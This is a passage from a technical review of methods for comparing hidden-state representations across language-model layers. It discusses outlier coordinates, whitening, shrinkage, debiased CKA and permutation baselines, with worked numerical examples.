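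Yang and colleagues masked the 1% of each model's coordinates with the largest average absolute values over all layers and all tokens of 64 texts. This removed 20 of the student's 2,048 coordinates and 25 of the teacher's 2,560. The largest coordinate was 47 times the median in the student and 57 times in the teacher. After masking, the best-matching layers were closer to the same relative depth in the two models. The correction was partial, since none of the student's layers matched teacher layers 16 to 26. The last layers of the two models matched weakly, with a CKA of 0.38.

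A second measure, a projected cosine, dropped from 0.88 to 0.29 when Yang and colleagues masked the coordinates. It uses a fixed linear map to translate the student's hidden state into the teacher's coordinates, then takes the cosine between the result and the teacher's own hidden state. The map passes through only eight dimensions, which come from the teacher's principal components, and the masked coordinates accounted for 43% of its energy (its summed squared weights). This measure therefore depends heavily on the largest coordinates, and the drop is probably larger than masking would cause in a score that uses all directions. There is no comparable before-and-after figure for CKA in the middle layers, because the paper presents those scores as heatmaps.

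They also tested whether the large coordinates interfered with the student's training. Their baseline method trains the student to match the teacher's hidden states at every layer. Leaving the large coordinates out of the training loss made the student worse in every recipe that kept matching hidden states to the end. It should have helped if those coordinates only interfered with training.

| Training recipe | MATH-500, all coordinates | MATH-500, top 1% masked |
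|---|---|---|
| Match hidden states at every layer | 11.33 | 5.60 |
| The same, plus the teacher's token predictions | 55.57 | 45.25 |
| Match only the last layer, plus token predictions | 54.75 | 42.00 |
| The same, but phase out the matching over ten steps | 59.72 | 59.35 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, and in the first row the student ended up worse than it started even without masking. But the drops in the next two rows are over ten points, so the masked coordinates are probably not just noise.

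However, the training result doesn't show that the unmasked similarity scores are correct. Masking may well be right for measuring similarity even if it is wrong for training, because the masked coordinates, like rogue dimensions, may set the scale for all the others while carrying little information about which tokens are alike.

Masked CKA also did not predict how well a student performed. The student trained with the recipe in the last row scored 5.55 points higher than one trained on token predictions alone, but its last layer was slightly less similar to the teacher's after masking (CKA of 0.546 versus 0.570).

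### One token among thousands

A debugging problem provides the simplest case for excluding tokens. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) averaged the hidden states of each word's tokens and compared the averages by cosine. In the models that process text from left to right, almost all pairs of words, even random ones, had a cosine of about 1.000, because one token at the start of the input dominated every average. Cárdenas Piepereit then excluded the first position, but still suspected that large coordinates were distorting CKA and relied mainly on a nearest-neighbour score. The observation is informal but easy to reproduce on paper.

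The massive activation in LLaMA2-7B has a value of 2,622. If the rest of each hidden state has a length of about 20, two texts of 1,000 tokens that share only this activation still have an expected cosine of about 0.945 between their averaged hidden states. For words of two or three tokens, the expected cosine rounds to 1.000.

CKA is even more sensitive. In a sample of 1,000 tokens with these lengths, the single extreme token accounts for about 94% of the variance after centering. If it is extreme at both layers, CKA is above 0.99 regardless of the other 999 tokens. Collecting more texts doesn't reduce the effect, because every text has its own first token. With texts of 512 tokens, the first tokens would account for about 97% of the variance.

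An extreme token can also lower CKA. Davari and colleagues (2023) showed that shifting a subset of the points can change CKA considerably. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, cites their work as showing that such changes can occur without any change in the model's behaviour.

The principal-component formula shows how much a single outlying token can lower CKA. If two layers are identical and one of n tokens is then moved very far from the others at the second layer only, that layer's first component just separates the moved token from the rest. If the token was typical before the move, CKA falls from 1 to about √R / n, where R is the effective dimension of the unchanged layer. With 1,000 tokens and an effective dimension of 100, CKA falls to about 0.01, even though the relations among the other 999 tokens have not changed.

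Massive activations could therefore create sharp boundaries in a heatmap of CKA scores between layers. In LLaMA2-7B, where they last from layer 2 to layer 30, CKA should be high between any two layers in that range and low between those layers and the ones outside it, as long as the sample includes the affected tokens. This pattern resembles the block of similar middle layers that Ding and colleagues took as a sign of redundancy. Recomputing the scores without the extreme tokens would show whether massive activations produce that block.

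### Biases that deletion adds

**Researchers must choose how many components or coordinates to remove, and the score can depend heavily on that choice.** The studies in this section range from removing one component to masking 40 coordinates (the top 1% in Qwen3-8B). In tests against human ratings of word similarity, the best number differed between models.

An artificial example shows how unstable the result can be. Suppose the component variances at both layers are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and that the layers share every odd-numbered component exactly but have nothing in common in the even-numbered ones.

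| Components removed from both layers | CKA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 |

Real layers are unlikely to alternate so neatly, but someone who chose the number after seeing the scores could report these layers as either similar or different. Scores for a range of numbers are more informative than a score for just one.

Token exclusion has the same weakness if researchers choose the tokens by their effect on the score. Removing the points with the largest values along the first component necessarily shrinks that component. A rule fixed in advance, such as excluding the first position or every hidden state above a certain norm, avoids this problem.

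**Deletion can remove real signal.** In the four-token example, one coordinate is +50 for tokens A and D and −50 for B and C at both layers. Deleting that coordinate lowers CKA from 0.998 to 0, even though both layers group A with D and B with C. Standardizing instead gives 0.5, which is arguably a better description.

Something similar may apply to LLaMA 2, where Liu and colleagues associate the top three components with the step from a chain of reasoning to its conclusion. In all five instruction-tuned models they tested, the layers where CKA drops most are also the ones that fine-tuning changes most. The correlation was weak or absent in the base LLaMA-2-7B. At least in the tuned models, then, an uncorrected score that depends on a few components contains some information about how the layers behave.

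**Removing the top components from each layer separately can remove different content from each.** Suppose two layers have the same two components, with variances of 10 and 9 at the first layer and 9 and 10 at the second. Their CKA is 180/181, or 0.994. Removing the top component from each layer leaves the second component at one layer and the first at the other, so CKA drops to 0 even though the layers differ only slightly in the relative size of their components. Liu and colleagues found nearly equal variances at the top of the spectrum, so such swaps are plausible in practice.

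The risk is also high near the end of a model. At layer 30 of LLaMA2-7B, the first component may reflect little more than one extreme token. If that token is no longer extreme at the last layer, the first component there may reflect the content of the text. Removing the first component from both layers would then remove an artefact from layer 30 but information about the text from the last layer.

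Layers of the same model share the coordinates of the residual stream, so one remedy is to compute principal components from both layers together and remove the same directions from each. Each layer's hidden states first need rescaling to the same overall size, because otherwise the layer with larger norms would dominate the components. Masking a fixed list of coordinates, as Yang and colleagues did within each model, also removes the same coordinates at every layer. But a list based on averages over all layers may miss a coordinate that becomes large only at the end of the model.

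### Comparing a cleaned layer with the original

Raju tested how strongly CKA reacts to deletion by comparing synthetic data after each deletion with the original data, whose variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The debiased version of CKA corrects for sample size and can be negative.

| Components removed | CKA with the original | Debiased CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
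| 1 | 0.273 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 0.016 | −0.027 |
| 30 | 0.003 | −0.075 |

The ordinary CKA scores follow almost exactly from the principal-component formula. When one dataset is a copy of the other without its first k components, the formula reduces to

CKA = √( Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ² / Σ λᵢ² )

For these variances, the result is 0.276 after removing one component and 0.135 after removing two. The first component accounts for about 61% of the variance but 92% of the sum of squared variances.

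Deleting 30 principal components from only one dataset brings CKA near zero, even though the remaining directions are identical in both. Removing the same 30 components from both would give a CKA of exactly 1. The smaller components therefore contribute little to CKA as long as one side keeps its large ones. When comparing layers, both need the same treatment, because a cleaned layer will look unlike an untreated one even if the model changed nothing between them.

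Raju repeated the test with centered data, with centered data scaled to equal lengths, and with whitened data, in which the principal components are rescaled to equal variance. After 30 deletions, debiased CKA was −0.076 for the raw data, −0.076 and −0.083 for the two centered versions, and −0.054 for the whitened one. Whether the result holds under whitening depends on whether the whitening or the deletion came first. Raju lists whitening as preprocessing, which suggests that it came first, but doesn't state the order when describing the test.

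Full whitening gives all directions the same variance, which leaves no top components to delete. Deleting any 30 of 300 whitened directions would give an ordinary CKA of √(270/300) = 0.95 between the full and reduced data. If deletion comes first, whitening enlarges the small components that remain. Raju used a softened form of whitening, with a shrinkage setting of 0.1, which leaves the variances somewhat unequal. The −0.054 is therefore a result for partly whitened data and isn't evidence of what deletion does after full whitening.

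## Whitening

Whitening gives every direction in a layer the same variance, so it doesn't require choosing how many components to delete. Standardization equalizes the variance of each coordinate but leaves the correlations between coordinates, which whitening removes. Whitening therefore stops high-variance directions from dominating even when they don't align with a single coordinate, but it also gives the lowest-variance directions as much weight as the highest-variance ones.

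### Two ways to whiten a layer

The centered hidden states at one layer form an n by d matrix X with covariance matrix Σ = XᵀX / n. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries are their covariances. Whitening multiplies X by a matrix W chosen so that the covariance matrix of XW is the identity, which means that every new coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated.

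To find W, write Σ as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal components and the diagonal matrix Λ holds their variances. There are two common choices:

PCA whitening: W = UΛ^(−1/2)

ZCA whitening: W = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ = Σ^(−1/2)

PCA whitening and ZCA (zero-phase component analysis) whitening both express each hidden state in terms of its principal components and divide each component by its standard deviation. PCA whitening stops there, so its first coordinate is the layer's first principal component. ZCA then rotates the result back towards the original coordinates. Of all the maps that whiten a layer, ZCA moves the hidden states least on average.

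This last rotation matters for cross-layer cosine, which is meaningless between layers that were PCA-whitened separately because their axes no longer correspond. In the earlier example, components a and b have variances of 10 and 9 at one layer and 9 and 10 at the other. PCA whitening lists the larger component first, so a token becomes (a, b) at one layer and (b, a) at the other. A token with a = 1 and b = 0 then has a cosine of 0, and over many tokens the positive and negative cosines roughly cancel, although the layers barely differ. ZCA whitening keeps a and b in place and gives a cosine of 1. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so PCA whitening can turn a cosine of 1 into −1.

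CKA doesn't have this problem. The whitened Gram matrix is XWWᵀXᵀ, which equals XΣ⁻¹Xᵀ for both forms because the extra rotation cancels. Between-token cosine is also the same for both forms.

ZCA doesn't guarantee a fair cross-layer cosine either. If the later layer stretches the hidden states along directions that aren't principal components, the two whitened layers can be rotated relative to each other. Fitting one whitening map to both layers together avoids this, but then the variances within each layer aren't exactly equal.

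For two vectors u and v at the same layer, whitening and cosine combine into one formula:

whitened cosine = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √( uᵀΣ⁻¹u · vᵀΣ⁻¹v )

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this formula to compare the direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning in Qwen2.5 models with the direction that separates refusals from compliance. In the 7B model, the whitened cosine between the two directions fell from 0.26 at the first layer to −0.75 at the second-to-last.

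These numbers rely on a covariance matrix Σ estimated from only 600 hidden states with 3,584 coordinates each. Because 600 points can vary in at most 599 directions, at least 2,985 directions have an estimated variance of zero, and Σ has an inverse only because Zhu and colleagues add 0.001 to every variance. The inverse gives these zero-variance directions the largest weight, 1/0.001 = 1,000, so the result may depend mostly on parts of the two vectors about which the sample contains no information.

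### Whitened CKA is a canonical correlation score

In the principal-component formula for CKA, each term (uᵢ·vⱼ)² has a weight equal to the product of two variances. Whitening sets all of these variances to 1. For layers with d₁ and d₂ dimensions, this leaves

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(d₁d₂)

The double sum is the sum of the squared canonical correlations. The first canonical correlation, ρ₁, is the highest correlation that any weighted sum of one layer's coordinates can reach with any weighted sum of the other's. The second, ρ₂, is the highest that is possible using sums uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. These correlations are the singular values of the table of dot products uᵢ·vⱼ, and the squared singular values of any table add up to the sum of its squared entries. Therefore

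whitened CKA = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …) / √(d₁d₂)

For layers of equal width, this is the average squared canonical correlation.

After whitening, a single dominant direction can no longer produce a high score. In the earlier example, where two layers share one component with half the variance and each have 100 unrelated components, CKA falls from 0.99 to 1/101, or about 0.01. A massive activation at one token also counts as only one component among thousands.

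Whitened CKA does not detect some large changes. A layer that shrinks half of its input's directions by a factor of 1,000 still scores 1 against that input, as does one that mixes all coordinates through any invertible matrix. The score falls only if the layer does something a linear map can't undo, such as bringing in information from other tokens.

Whitened CKA is also very sensitive to some small changes. Suppose half the directions have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half 0.05, and a layer adds an unrelated update with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every direction. The update is only about 7% as long as the hidden state, and ordinary CKA between the states before and after the update is 0.997. Whitened CKA is 0.75, because the update is as large as the hidden state in half of the directions. Two late layers could look almost identical under ordinary CKA and clearly different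 after whitening. Which score is more informative depends on whether the rest of the model uses the low-variance directions.

### Too few tokens

Whitening makes CKA need far more data. After centering, the lists uᵢ and vⱼ lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. If two layers are unrelated, the squared dot product of two such unit-length lists is 1/(n − 1) on average. With d dimensions per layer there are d² of these terms, and the formula divides their sum by d, so the expected score is

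d / (n − 1)

This is a special case of the chance level that any CKA score has. The calculation for a layer with 4,096 coordinates is as follows.

| Tokens | Expected whitened CKA of unrelated layers |
|---|---|
| 4,097 | 1.00 |
| 10,001 | 0.41 |
| 40,961 | 0.10 |
| 409,601 | 0.01 |

When d is at least n − 1 and the data have full rank, every pair of layers scores exactly 1, whether or not the layers are related. The whitened directions then span all n − 1 dimensions, so every layer has the same Gram matrix, with n − 1 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. All tokens are therefore equally far apart.

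Debiased CKA can't fix this. It ignores the diagonal and measures how the remaining entries vary. Here those entries are all equal, so its numerator and denominator are both 0. In code, rounding errors may turn 0/0 into an arbitrary number that looks like a real score.

Other similarity scores fail in the same way. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score unaffected by all invertible linear maps must give the same result for every full-rank layer with at least as many dimensions as samples. This is because, for any two such layers, an invertible map turns one into the other, and by definition that map doesn't change the score.

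Collecting more tokens solves this problem but doesn't answer the deeper objection from Kornblith and colleagues. Two layers that share only their 100 highest-variance directions get the same whitened CKA as two that share only their 100 lowest-variance directions. With 4,096 dimensions, both pairs score 0.024. Kornblith and colleagues also object that gradient descent learns first along the highest-variance directions, so training depends on their relative variance.

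Estimating the covariance from a separate, larger sample avoids the exact tie. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) did this in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* to compare transformers with Mamba, an architecture that uses a recurrent state instead of attention and spreads its variance much more evenly than transformers do. They computed one ZCA map per layer from about 10,000 tokens of general text, then applied it to sentences expressing one kind of fact at a time, such as people's occupations. Whitening each set of sentences with its own covariance would have given every set the same covariance and made the comparison trivial. The two architectures were much more similar within each kind of fact than on general text.

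Some of that difference may come from sample size. Pythia-1.4B (the transformer) and Mamba-1.4B have 2,048 coordinates each, so unrelated layers would score about 0.20 by chance on whitened general text. The dataset of facts has at most 1,000 facts per category. With 1,000 samples of equal-variance noise in 2,048 dimensions, CKA between unrelated layers would be about 0.67. Real hidden states for a single kind of fact vary in fewer directions, which lowers this figure, but the CKA formula that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz use does not correct for sample size. The difference also appears without whitening, but small samples inflate ordinary CKA too.

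### Do the coordinates mean anything?

The main theoretical argument for whitening is that a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) considers a hidden state h that the next step multiplies by a matrix W. Replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, leaves the output Wh unchanged but generally changes the cosines between hidden states.

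Cain tested this on two small networks. In a handwritten-digit classifier, the change of coordinates left every prediction the same but shifted the cosine between two hidden states by 0.13 on average. The overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change was 0.72, where 1 means identical neighbours. The other, an image network, had a similar overlap, although its cosines shifted by only 0.05.

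Whitening removes the ambiguity because, whatever D is, the whitened hidden states differ only by a rotation, which doesn't change between-token cosine or CKA. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) argues similarly that whitening a language model's residual stream doesn't change the predicted tokens as long as the unembedding, the matrix that converts hidden states into token scores, absorbs the inverse of the whitening map.

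However, both arguments require a linear map to be applied directly to the hidden state, whereas a transformer block applies its weights to a normalized copy. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a hidden state by the root mean square of its coordinates. A rotation doesn't change the root mean square, but doubling one coordinate changes it by a different factor for each token, which no fixed weight matrix can compensate for.

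This leaves the residual stream with much less freedom than Cain's networks have:

- **Rotations.** *ARO* (2026) describes an exact symmetry of RMSNorm transformers: rotating the residual stream changes nothing if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it rotates accordingly. All layers have to share the same rotation.
- **Reordering and sign flips.** RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if these gains stay separate and differ between coordinates, the only rotations or reflections that preserve the model's function are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. Absorbing the gains into the neighbouring weights restores full rotations.
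- **LayerNorm.** This older normalization also subtracts the average of a vector's own coordinates. In its original form, it allows reorderings and a single sign flip of all coordinates together. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that LayerNorm can be rewritten as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction and the gains into neighbouring layers, which again allows rotations.

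Sweeney also checked the restriction numerically. Changes that it permits moved the output scores of seven models by at most 0.00013. Flipping the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved that model's scores by 105.8.

Rotating all layers by the same rotation changes neither kind of cosine, nor linear CKA, so the ordinary scores already ignore the residual stream's freedom to be rotated. Whitening also discards differences in scale that affect what the model computes. The argument for whitening is stronger inside an attention head because, as *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) notes, any invertible map can be applied to the head's queries without changing the attention scores if the inverse is applied to its keys.

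It may also be stronger when comparing different models, which can store similar content at different scales. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation that carries steering vectors (vectors added to hidden states to change a model's behaviour) from one model to another. Partly whitening both models before fitting the rotation closed most of the gap between the rotation and an unrestricted linear map. In transfers between language models, partial whitening raised the rank correlation for the vectors' side effects from 0.72 to 0.77 in late layers and from 0.78 to 0.84 in layers near the middle.

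A more modest argument for whitening, which doesn't depend on arbitrary coordinates, is that a direction's variance is a poor guide to how much information it holds. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained simple classifiers to read facts from hidden states and then removed the largest principal components. Accuracy fell about equally in transformers and Mamba, even though the first component holds a far larger share of the variance in transformers. This is a good reason to limit the influence of dominant directions, but it doesn't justify giving equal weight to thousands of directions with very little variance.

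### How much whitening magnifies small directions

Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, measured the effect of whitening in image encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector. They used CLIP ViT-L/14 to turn 5,000 images into vectors with 768 coordinates. Whitening reduced the 95 leading directions' share of the vectors' average squared length from 66% to 12%. In DINOv2, another image encoder, the share of the 205 leading directions fell from 69% to 27%.

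Whitening gives all d directions the same variance, so any k of them hold k/d of the total. With 768 directions, the leading 95 hold 12%. In a language model with 4,096 coordinates, they would hold 2.3%, and the other 97.7% would come from directions that varied little before whitening, including any noise in them.

It is harder to say how much of this is noise. Ahnouch and Elaachak model the smaller directions as noise whose strength varies from image to image, and they found that this strength carries information. Images unlike most others in the sample have larger values across the smaller directions. When they used the whitened length to detect images from unfamiliar datasets, the smaller directions alone did as well as all directions together. In one test with a CLIP encoder, both scored about 0.90 on detection, where 0.5 is chance, while the leading directions alone scored 0.41.

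Low-variance directions can help detect unusual inputs, but they may not be useful for comparing layers. If their individual values are mostly noise and only their overall strength is informative, whitened CKA gives most of its weight to patterns that may differ between layers even when the main content matches. This would bias the score downwards when there are enough tokens. With too few, chance similarity also raises the score, so the two errors can partly cancel.

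Whitening can also change a study's conclusions without showing whether the original or the whitened result is right. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applied ZCA whitening to seven embedding models before running word association tests, which use cosines to measure, for example, whether some groups of words are closer to pleasant words than others. Some associations lost statistical significance and others gained it.

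### Ridge terms, shrinkage and truncation

In practice, researchers rarely whiten completely. They use one of three methods to limit how far small directions grow.

**A ridge term** adds a small number ε to every variance before inverting it, so a component with variance λ is divided by √(λ + ε) instead of √λ. Zhu and colleagues used ε = 0.001, which halves the whitened variance of a component with variance 0.001 but has almost no effect on one with variance 1. Because the residual stream grows as it passes through the model, the same ε may whiten late layers more strongly than early ones.

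**Shrinkage** adapts to the scale of each layer by mixing the covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix:

Σ′ = (1 − η)Σ + η · (trace of Σ / d) · I

The trace divided by d is the average variance. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses this formula to prevent directions with almost no variance from producing artificially large scores. At η = 0 the whitening is complete, and at η = 1 it only rescales the whole layer, which leaves CKA unchanged. At η = 0.1, directions with 100 times, 1 times and 0.01 times the average variance end up with variances of 1.11, 1 and 0.09, respectively. High variances therefore become nearly equal, while very low ones stay low. Shrinkage also keeps comparisons from all getting the same score when there are too few tokens, but it doesn't remove the upward bias of small samples.

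**Truncation** whitens only the largest components and discards the rest. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (Shu, Zheng et al., 2026) uses it to find training examples similar to a given task. Truncation also lowers the score that unrelated layers get by chance, since only the remaining components count. With 100 components and 10,001 tokens, that score is 0.01 instead of 0.41. But the score then depends on how many components are kept, much as top-component removal depends on how many are deleted.

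Using a whitening method often matters more than which one is used. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compared several ways of inverting the covariance of hidden states in a system that detects harmful prompts. Its table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100. The last column shows results when training data are scarce.

| Covariance used | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 100 examples |
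|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularized | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| Variances only, no correlations | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Ridge of 0.01 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage chooses η from the data. According to the paper, it is especially useful when data are scarce, but in the table the fixed ridge does better with 100 examples. Standardization, which uses only the variances, comes within about 1.5 points of the best method on all three models. Using the correlations between coordinates therefore added little in this task, and inverting them without regularization was very harmful.

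Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested how well the whitened similarity between a vision encoder and a language model predicts the performance of the combined system. They trained all 210 combinations of 70 vision encoders and three language models. They used PCA whitening with a ridge of 0.0001, because complete whitening amplified the low-variance directions too much. Halving the ridge, multiplying it by five, or discarding the smallest components before whitening made little difference.

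One of the scores they tested, representational similarity analysis, compares two tables of pairwise similarities, as CKA does. Its rank correlation with performance rose from 0.02 to 0.71 after whitening. This is the strongest sign that regularized whitening can make such scores more informative, although the result comes from matching images with text rather than comparing layers of one model.

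In the same experiment, the rank correlation for a canonical correlation score rose from 0.22 to 0.45. This is puzzling because whitening can't change an exact canonical correlation, which ignores every invertible linear map. The gain must come from some other step, perhaps scaling all vectors to the same length after whitening or regularizing the canonical correlation. Some of the improvement in the other scores may have the same source.

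## Debiased CKA and permutation baselines

Unrelated layers get a positive CKA score in any finite sample, and whitening raises that score because it spreads the variance over more directions. Debiased CKA changes the formula so that unrelated layers score about 0. A permutation baseline measures what unrelated layers would score by shuffling the tokens of one layer and recomputing the ordinary CKA score. Both corrections matter most for low and moderate scores and barely change a late-layer score close to 1.

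### Why unrelated layers score above zero

The diagonal of a Gram matrix holds each token's dot product with itself, which is its squared length. These entries are positive at every layer, so they raise the CKA between two layers even if the layers have nothing else in common.

A permutation baseline estimates how much of a CKA score would remain if the layers were unrelated. It keeps one layer fixed and randomly reassigns the other layer's hidden states among the tokens. This destroys any relation between the layers but keeps the geometry of each. Let K′ and L′ be the centered Gram matrices for n tokens.

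1. Shuffling moves diagonal entries of L′ only to other places on the diagonal. On average, each diagonal place therefore receives trace(L′)/n.
2. Centering makes all entries of L′ add up to 0, so the off-diagonal entries add up to −trace(L′). On average, each off-diagonal place receives −trace(L′)/(n(n − 1)).
3. Multiplying these averages by the entries of K′ and adding up gives trace(K′) · trace(L′)/(n − 1).
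4. Shuffling doesn't change the denominator of CKA, because the squared entries of L′ have the same sum in any order.

Dividing gives the average CKA over all random re-pairings:

chance CKA = √(D₁ · D₂) / (n − 1)

Here D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of K′ and L′. The formula is exact for any data. Whitening with enough tokens makes both effective dimensions equal to d, so the chance level for whitened layers is d/(n − 1).

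For Gaussian noise with p independent columns of equal variance, a sample of n rows has an effective dimension of about (n − 1)p/(n + p). With 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, that is 511.5. Two independent noise matrices of this size have a chance CKA of 511.5/1,023 = 0.50.

Murphy and colleagues compared a reference noise matrix of this size with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The formula gives chance scores of 0.07 at 10 columns, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. With the reference fixed at 1,024 columns, the chance score can't pass 0.71, although Murphy and colleagues write that random data can drive ordinary CKA to its maximum. The score approaches 1 only if both matrices have far more columns than rows. Debiased CKA showed no similarity at any width.

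They found the same problem in real recordings. They compared the layers of two image networks with brain activity from people looking at the same pictures, then repeated the comparison with the pictures shuffled so that they no longer matched the recordings. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer with or without shuffling. For brain scans (fMRI), it was only slightly higher in the correct order than in the shuffled one, and for magnetic recordings (MEG) the two were equal. Debiased CKA was slightly positive for the correctly ordered fMRI data and 0 for the shuffled fMRI data and all the MEG data. A rising curve across layers can therefore come entirely from changes in effective dimension.

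In language models, the number of coordinates overstates this bias, because a few directions with large variance keep the effective dimension low. If two layers have roughly Gaussian hidden states and would each have an effective dimension of D with unlimited data, their chance CKA on n tokens is about D/(D + n − 1). In the earlier example, one component holds half the layer's variance and 100 equal components share the rest. The effective dimension is about 4, so two such layers have a chance CKA of about 0.008 on 500 tokens. Removing the dominant component raises the effective dimension to 100 and the chance CKA to about 0.17. Standardization can also raise both. Debiasing CKA is therefore more important after one of these corrections than it is for raw layers.

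The bias also raises the scores of layers that are related. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove that at a fixed sample size, the CKA of two partly related noise matrices approaches 1 as they get wider, whatever its true value. If the true CKA is 0.25, their construction gives a CKA of about 0.63 with 1,024 samples and 1,024 columns.

### Debiased CKA step by step

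The numerator of CKA, divided by (n − 1)², is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). CKA is the HSIC of two layers divided by the geometric mean of each layer's HSIC with itself. Murphy and colleagues credit the unbiased estimator of HSIC to Song and colleagues, and a numerically more stable form of it to Székely and Rizzo. Kornblith and colleagues used this form in CKA in an updated version of their paper.

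The estimator is an average over sets of tokens in which no token occurs twice, so no token is ever multiplied by itself. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, write out the calculation:

1. Compute the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ without centering them, and set every diagonal entry to 0.
2. "U-center" both tables. From each off-diagonal entry, subtract its row's sum divided by n − 2 and its column's sum divided by n − 2. Then add the sum of the whole table divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). The diagonal stays at 0.
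3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products. Dividing the sum by n(n − 3) gives the unbiased HSIC, which requires at least four tokens.
4. Divide by the square root of the product of the two layers' own HSIC values, computed in the same way. The factor n(n − 3) cancels.

Deleting the diagonal after ordinary centering removes only part of the bias, because centering has already mixed the diagonal values into all the other entries.

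After U-centering, the off-diagonal entries in each row sum to 0. Averaged over random shuffles, each off-diagonal entry is therefore 0, so the average debiased CKA over all re-pairings is exactly 0.

The four-token example shows how this leads to negative scores. Ordinary CKA is 0 there because the earlier layer groups A with B and the later one groups A with C. A random re-pairing would make the groups match one time in three, so 0 is below the chance level of 1/3. After U-centering, the earlier layer's table has 133 for the pairs AB and CD and −67 for the other four pairs. The later layer's table has 133 for AC and BD and −67 for the rest, so the debiased CKA is −0.5. Across all re-pairings, a third of the debiased scores are 1 and the rest are −0.5, which average to 0.

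A negative score means two layers are less similar than shuffled layers are on average. With hundreds of tokens, negative scores are usually close to 0. Replacing them with 0 before averaging over texts or layer pairs would bring back an upward bias.

If all tokens lie equally far from the average token and both layers have the same effective dimension, the two versions of CKA have a simple relation:

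debiased CKA = (CKA − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the chance level. The formula shows why debiasing does so little to the usual late-layer result.

| Ordinary CKA | Debiased, c = 0.05 | Debiased, c = 0.17 | Debiased, c = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Two late layers with a CKA of 0.98 still look almost identical after a correction for a chance level of 0.50. The correction lowers smaller scores more, which widens the gap between these two layers and less similar ones.

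### Minibatches and the bias that remains

Computing CKA on a whole dataset means keeping every hidden state in memory. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this in their study of image networks by working in batches of 256 images. They computed the three unbiased HSIC values for each batch, averaged each value over all batches, and then calculated CKA from the averages. They proved that the result converges to the value for the whole dataset.

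This works only with the unbiased estimator. With ordinary HSIC, two unrelated layers with an effective dimension of 100 would score about 0.28 in batches of 256, no matter how many batches there were. For language models, each batch should also mix tokens from many texts. If every batch held a single text, the score would leave out all differences between texts.

Debiased CKA is still a biased estimate of the true CKA, even though the three HSIC estimates it combines are unbiased, because it is a ratio. Suppose a numerator is always 2 and a denominator is 1 or 3 equally often. The average numerator divided by the average denominator is 1, but the average of the two possible ratios is 1.33. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N if N independent HSIC estimates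 are averaged before dividing. Averaging over batches first, as Nguyen and colleagues do, therefore also reduces this bias. In Chun and colleagues' tests, it was much smaller than the bias they set out to correct.

### Unrecorded neurons

The main concern of Chun and colleagues is that a brain recording captures only a small sample of the neurons in a region. Debiased CKA corrects for having few stimuli but not for having few neurons. Each layer's HSIC with itself uses the same neurons twice, which makes the denominator too large and the score too low. If γ is the effective dimension of the full population and Q the number of recorded neurons, the expected score is approximately

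true CKA / √( (1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁) · (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂) )

Two populations with identical geometry and an effective dimension of 300 would score only 0.40 if experimenters recorded 200 neurons from each. Chun and colleagues correct this by leaving out the terms that pair a neuron with itself.

Language models don't have this problem when researchers use every coordinate of a layer, because they are measuring the whole population. The problem returns if they keep only a random subset of the coordinates to save memory. For example, 200 random coordinates from a layer with an effective dimension of 300 would have the same problem as the recording.

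Applying the neuron correction to complete layers can distort the score. In a simulation with a partly shared signal, Gröger and colleagues found that the correction kept the score near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. The correction also depends on individual coordinates, so rotating a layer can change the score. An outlier dimension could push the score far above 1, because the correction removes that coordinate's product with itself from the denominator but leaves its products with the other layer in the numerator.

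### When debiasing changes the conclusion

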